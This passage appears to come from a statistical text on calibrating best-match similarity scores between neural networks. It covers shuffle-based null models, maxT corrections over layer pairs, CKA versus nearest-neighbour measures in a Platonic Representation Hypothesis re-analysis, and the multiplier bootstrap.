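The guarantee assumes exchangeable inputs, meaning that any pairing would be equally likely if the two networks were unrelated. Tokens from one document are not exchangeable with tokens from another. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that keep the dependence within each group.

The choice of what to shuffle can greatly change the chance floor. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 articles of equal length, and each unit is on throughout some articles and off throughout the others. With 100,000 candidates, shuffling individual tokens gives a floor of 0.004. Shuffling whole articles gives a floor of 0.14, because the sample contains only 1,000 independent inputs. Real units vary within articles as well as between them, so their floor should lie between these two values.

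Shuffling whole articles also keeps the tenth token of one article paired with the tenth token of another. Two neurons that track position in the article would still correlate after the shuffle, so the test would count their agreement as chance. This could be an advantage, depending on the claim being tested.

### Maxima over layers

Gröger and colleagues apply maxT to comparisons between networks, but they take each maximum over pairs of layers rather than pairs of units. Two networks with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers give $M = L_A L_B$ similarity scores.

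They begin with an upper bound on how much taking the maximum can inflate the result. Suppose that every chance score has mean $\mu$ and a tail no heavier than

$$P(S - \mu \ge t) \le e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2} .$$

The probability that the maximum exceeds $\mu + t$ is at most $M$ times this. Integrating over $t$ gives

$$E[S_{\max}] \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln M} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln M}} \le \mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M} .$$

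The bound holds even if the scores are correlated, as scores from neighbouring layers usually are. It is useful for describing how fast the maximum grows, but not for setting a threshold. Any similarity score between 0 and 1 satisfies the tail condition with $\sigma = 1/2$, and for 16,384 layer pairs that value gives a bound above 2.

#### The simulation with 2 to 128 layers

To test the correction, Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models with between 2 and 128 layers each. They drew every activation independently from a standard normal distribution, so the models had nothing in common. They compared the layers using linear CKA, with eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest raw score rose with the number of layers. After they calibrated it against maxima from shuffled data, using the same shuffle for every layer, it no longer depended on the number of layers.

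Going from 2 to 128 layers increases the number of pairs from 4 to 16,384. For independent normal scores, this raises the expected maximum from 1.0 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. But the mean is already high, because linear CKA on random activations averages about $(d/n)/(1 + d/n)$, which is 0.89 at this ratio of dimensions to inputs. Most of the chance floor in this simulation therefore comes from the width of the layers, and the search adds less.

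Gröger and colleagues also tried calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum, but the result still rose with depth. Each unrelated pair has a 5% chance of passing its own threshold. With four independent pairs, at least one passes 19% of the time. With 16,384 pairs, about 819 pass, and the researcher reports the highest. The shuffled data must therefore go through every step that produced the reported number, including selecting the maximum.

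#### The 204 vision–language pairs

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models are more similar to vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated this analysis with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 model pairs). They fed 1,024 images to the vision models and the matching texts to the language models, took the highest similarity over all layer pairs, and calibrated it with 500 shuffles. The table gives the correlation between language-model capability and similarity. Procrustes similarity measures how closely two sets of points coincide after the best rotation. Its row covers only 48 of the model pairs.

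| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

CKA and Procrustes similarity are global measures because they compare the whole arrangement of the inputs. The nearest-neighbour measure is local. For each input, it finds the ten most similar inputs in each network and calculates the fraction the two lists share. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the global arrangement.

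The correction hardly changed the nearest-neighbour result because the score expected by chance was already small. Two unrelated networks share on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours, which is about 0.01 here. If the inputs contribute independently, taking the maximum over a thousand layer pairs raises this chance score only to about 0.013. Linear CKA has a much higher chance score that also depends on layer width, so larger models can score higher without being more similar.

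The calibrated correlation for linear CKA is 0.45, still well above zero, so it is fairer to say that the trend "largely disappears" than that it "disappears". The figure also depends on the models. The RV coefficient is mathematically identical to linear CKA here, but its correlation on the 48-pair subset fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

All 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level for both the global and the local measures, mostly with the smallest $p$-value that 500 shuffles allow. The $p$-values therefore could not distinguish a measure with a strong trend from one with a weak trend. By contrast, a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs had raw scores near 1, but most of its calibrated scores were close to zero and not significant.

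#### What carries over to units

The same procedure applies with $M$ units in place of $M$ layer pairs, but the sizes of the corrections differ. A correlation between two units averages zero over shuffles, so it has no counterpart to CKA's baseline of 0.89, and nearly all of its shuffled floor is selection inflation. A search over units also has far more candidates, often tens of thousands instead of hundreds. The conclusion about nearest neighbours is not evidence for or against matching units, because two networks can represent the same inputs as similar without having any units in common.

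#### A later study with the same calibration

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method on the same 204 pairs, again with 500 shuffles and a maximum over layers. It disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. For each model, its global measure connects all 1,024 inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and then counts the links that two models share. The count depends on which inputs are linked but not on the distances between them.

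All 204 pairs remained significant on this measure, and its calibrated scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour scores. When You and colleagues also required the distances to agree, both scores dropped at almost the same rate. Under a moderately strict requirement, the local score fell to 5.8% of its original value and the global score to 5.5%. They conclude that, at both scales, models agree much more on relationships between inputs than on distances.

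The spanning tree may be less global than they suggest. A minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. This overlap could partly explain the high correlation between the two measures.

Still, shuffling let You et al. calibrate the maximum of their new score without working out its distribution. But calibration does not establish what a score measures, and two carefully calibrated studies of the same models reached different conclusions.

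### The multiplier bootstrap

Fan and colleagues estimate the distribution of the chance maximum by replacing the target with random noise. Their multiplier bootstrap draws $n$ independent standard normal numbers $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ and calculates

$$R = \max_j \frac{\left|\sum_t \xi_t\,(b_{jt} - \bar b_j)\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_t \xi_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{jt} - \bar b_j)^2}} ,$$

where $b_{jt}$ is candidate $j$'s activation on input $t$. Repeating this with new random numbers gives a distribution of maxima. As in maxT, the candidates' activations stay together, so the correlations among them survive.

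The bootstrap was accurate in simulations with 2,000 candidates and 400 to 1,200 observations. Its maxima exceeded the true 5% threshold between 4.3% and 5.2% of the time on average, for both independent and correlated candidates.

The bootstrap replaces the target's own distribution with a normal one, which is a serious weakness for rarely active features. In the earlier example, each feature was active on ten of a million inputs, and the largest of 16,384 chance correlations was usually 0.1. Shuffling the target reproduces that floor because the shuffled target still has ten active inputs, which can coincide with a candidate's. A normally distributed target has no such rare, large values, so the bootstrap would give a floor of about 0.004. The theory behind the bootstrap assumes thin tails, which these features do not have.

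#### A correlation of 0.92 that chance could beat

Fan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the gene-expression data mentioned earlier. They tried to predict the activity of CHRNA6, a gene studied in connection with nicotine addiction, from 47,292 other measurements on the same 90 people. Using the lasso, a regression method that keeps only a small set of predictors, they selected 25 of the measurements. A weighted sum of these 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with CHRNA6 activity.

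There are more than $10^{91}$ ways to choose 25 measurements from 47,292. According to the bootstrap, the best combination of 25 would typically have a correlation of 0.995 with pure noise. Only the selections of two or three measurements had correlations above the level that chance exceeds 10% of the time.

This comparison puts the lasso at a disadvantage because the benchmark approximates a search for the best possible 25 measurements, which the lasso does not perform. Failing to beat the benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the 25 measurements are unrelated to CHRNA6. By the principle that Gröger and colleagues follow, a fairer test would run the lasso itself on shuffled data.

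A second test is closer to unit matching because it looks for a single best candidate. Fan and colleagues took the part of CHRNA6's activity that the 25 measurements did not explain and found that its highest absolute correlation with any measurement was 0.49, with a bootstrap $p$-value of 0.001. This correlation was strong evidence even though one of 0.92 was not, because the search that produced the 0.92 was much larger.

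If the 47,292 candidates were independent, the exact density of a random cosine would give a maximum of 0.49 a $p$-value of about 0.05. The bootstrap $p$-value is much lower, partly because the measurements are correlated and partly because the unexplained part cannot correlate with the 25 selected measurements, or very strongly with measurements that resemble them.

Fan and colleagues distinguish between testing whether any candidate is related to the target and judging whether a particular selection is better than chance. A test may show that some relationship exists even if the selected variables fit no better than the best fit to noise. Similarly, evidence that a target unit is related to something in the second network is not evidence that its best match is its counterpart.

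### Ways to report the result

Suppose the best-match score is 0.60, and that chance maxima exceed a threshold of 0.56 in 5% of searches under one null model and a threshold of 0.14 under another. Three common summaries give quite different impressions:

| Summary | Threshold 0.56 | Threshold 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, observed − threshold | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Rescaled score, (observed − threshold)/(1 − threshold) | 0.09 | 0.53 |
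| Chance maxima that reach 0.60 | about 0.5% | practically none |

The last row assumes 100,000 candidates whose chance scores follow the density for random cosines.

The difference is easy to understand, but it has the same drawback as excess correlation. When the threshold is high, even an exact copy can exceed it only slightly.

The rescaled score, which Gröger and colleagues use, avoids this drawback in the same way as the universality score of Mahner and colleagues. However, rescaling exaggerates small differences when the threshold is high. With a threshold of 0.95, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.40. The result also depends on the scale of the original score. Squaring all the correlations first would change the two rescaled scores from 0.09 and 0.53 to 0.07 and 0.35.

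Squaring positive correlations does not change a percentile or $p$-value, because it preserves their order. But these measures give little information about the size of the effect. With 500 shuffles, no $p$-value can be below 0.002, so the two cases in the table would look similar even though one score is barely above its threshold and the other is more than four times its threshold.

Gröger and colleagues also tested $z$-scores, which divide a score's distance from the average chance score by the standard deviation of the chance scores. They found that $z$-scores can mislead when the chance distribution is skewed, as the distribution of a maximum usually is. A Gumbel variable is more than three standard deviations above its mean 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.13% for a normal variable. It is safest to report the raw score, the threshold and the null model used to set the threshold, along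 with any summary.

### Why the shuffled floor can be too low

The main objection to shuffling is that it removes the shared text along with any real match. For unrelated linear units that process the same text, the variance of a chance correlation is about $1/D + 1/n$, where $D$ is the effective dimension. By the covariance formula for shuffled scores, each score has a variance of exactly $1/(n-1)$, so shuffling reproduces the sampling noise but omits the $1/D$ term.

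With 100,000 candidates, 50 effective dimensions and a million independent inputs, the shuffled floor is 0.004, but the best match among unrelated linear units would typically score about 0.56. A best-match score of 0.40 would therefore have the smallest possible $p$-value in a shuffling test, even though a search among random units would nearly always find a higher one. Collecting more text widens the gap because it lowers only the shuffled floor.

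An experiment by Gröger and colleagues seems to answer this objection. They passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with layer width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This result probably depends on the inputs. If two random linear layers with $d$ units each receive inputs that vary equally in $D$ directions, their linear CKA with unlimited data is about $d/(D+d)$, which is close to zero only if the inputs vary in far more directions than the layers have units. With 50 directions and 1,000 units it is 0.95, and nearly all of that would be counted as real similarity after shuffling. Natural data seem closer to this case, since the untrained vision networks that Mahner and colleagues studied matched each other far better than they did when the photographs were shuffled.

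#### Rotating units instead of shuffling inputs

Meinshausen and colleagues define the maxT procedure for any set of transformations, not only shuffles, that would leave the distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis were true. A researcher can therefore keep the shared text, rotate the second network's layer at random so that random mixtures replace its units, and repeat the search. This turns the rotated-neuron baseline of Gurnee and colleagues into a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the second network's units are no better aligned with the target than arbitrary directions in the same layer. The test does not require exchangeable tokens because the inputs stay in their original order.

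Each null model supports a different claim:

| What the researcher changes | What a score above the threshold supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffles all the inputs | The two units respond to something in common |
| Shuffles inputs only among tokens of the same word | The units have more in common than their response to the current word |
| Replaces the candidates with random mixtures of them | Some individual unit fits the target better than arbitrary directions do |
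| Replaces the second network with an untrained one | Training contributed to the match |

With 100,000 candidates, the same target could have a 5% threshold of 0.14 when about 1,200 independent documents are shuffled and 0.56 when the candidates are random linear units with about 65 effective dimensions. A score of 0.60 would then be overwhelming evidence that the two networks respond to something in common, but much weaker evidence that the second network has a unit corresponding to the target.

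Shuffling sometimes gives a higher floor than a random mixture does. For the features that are on for ten of a million inputs, shuffling gives a floor of 0.1, but a random mixture spreads each shared input over thousands of candidates, which lowers the floor to about 0.004. The maximum correlation for a rarely active feature should therefore exceed both floors to support a claim that the feature has a counterpart.
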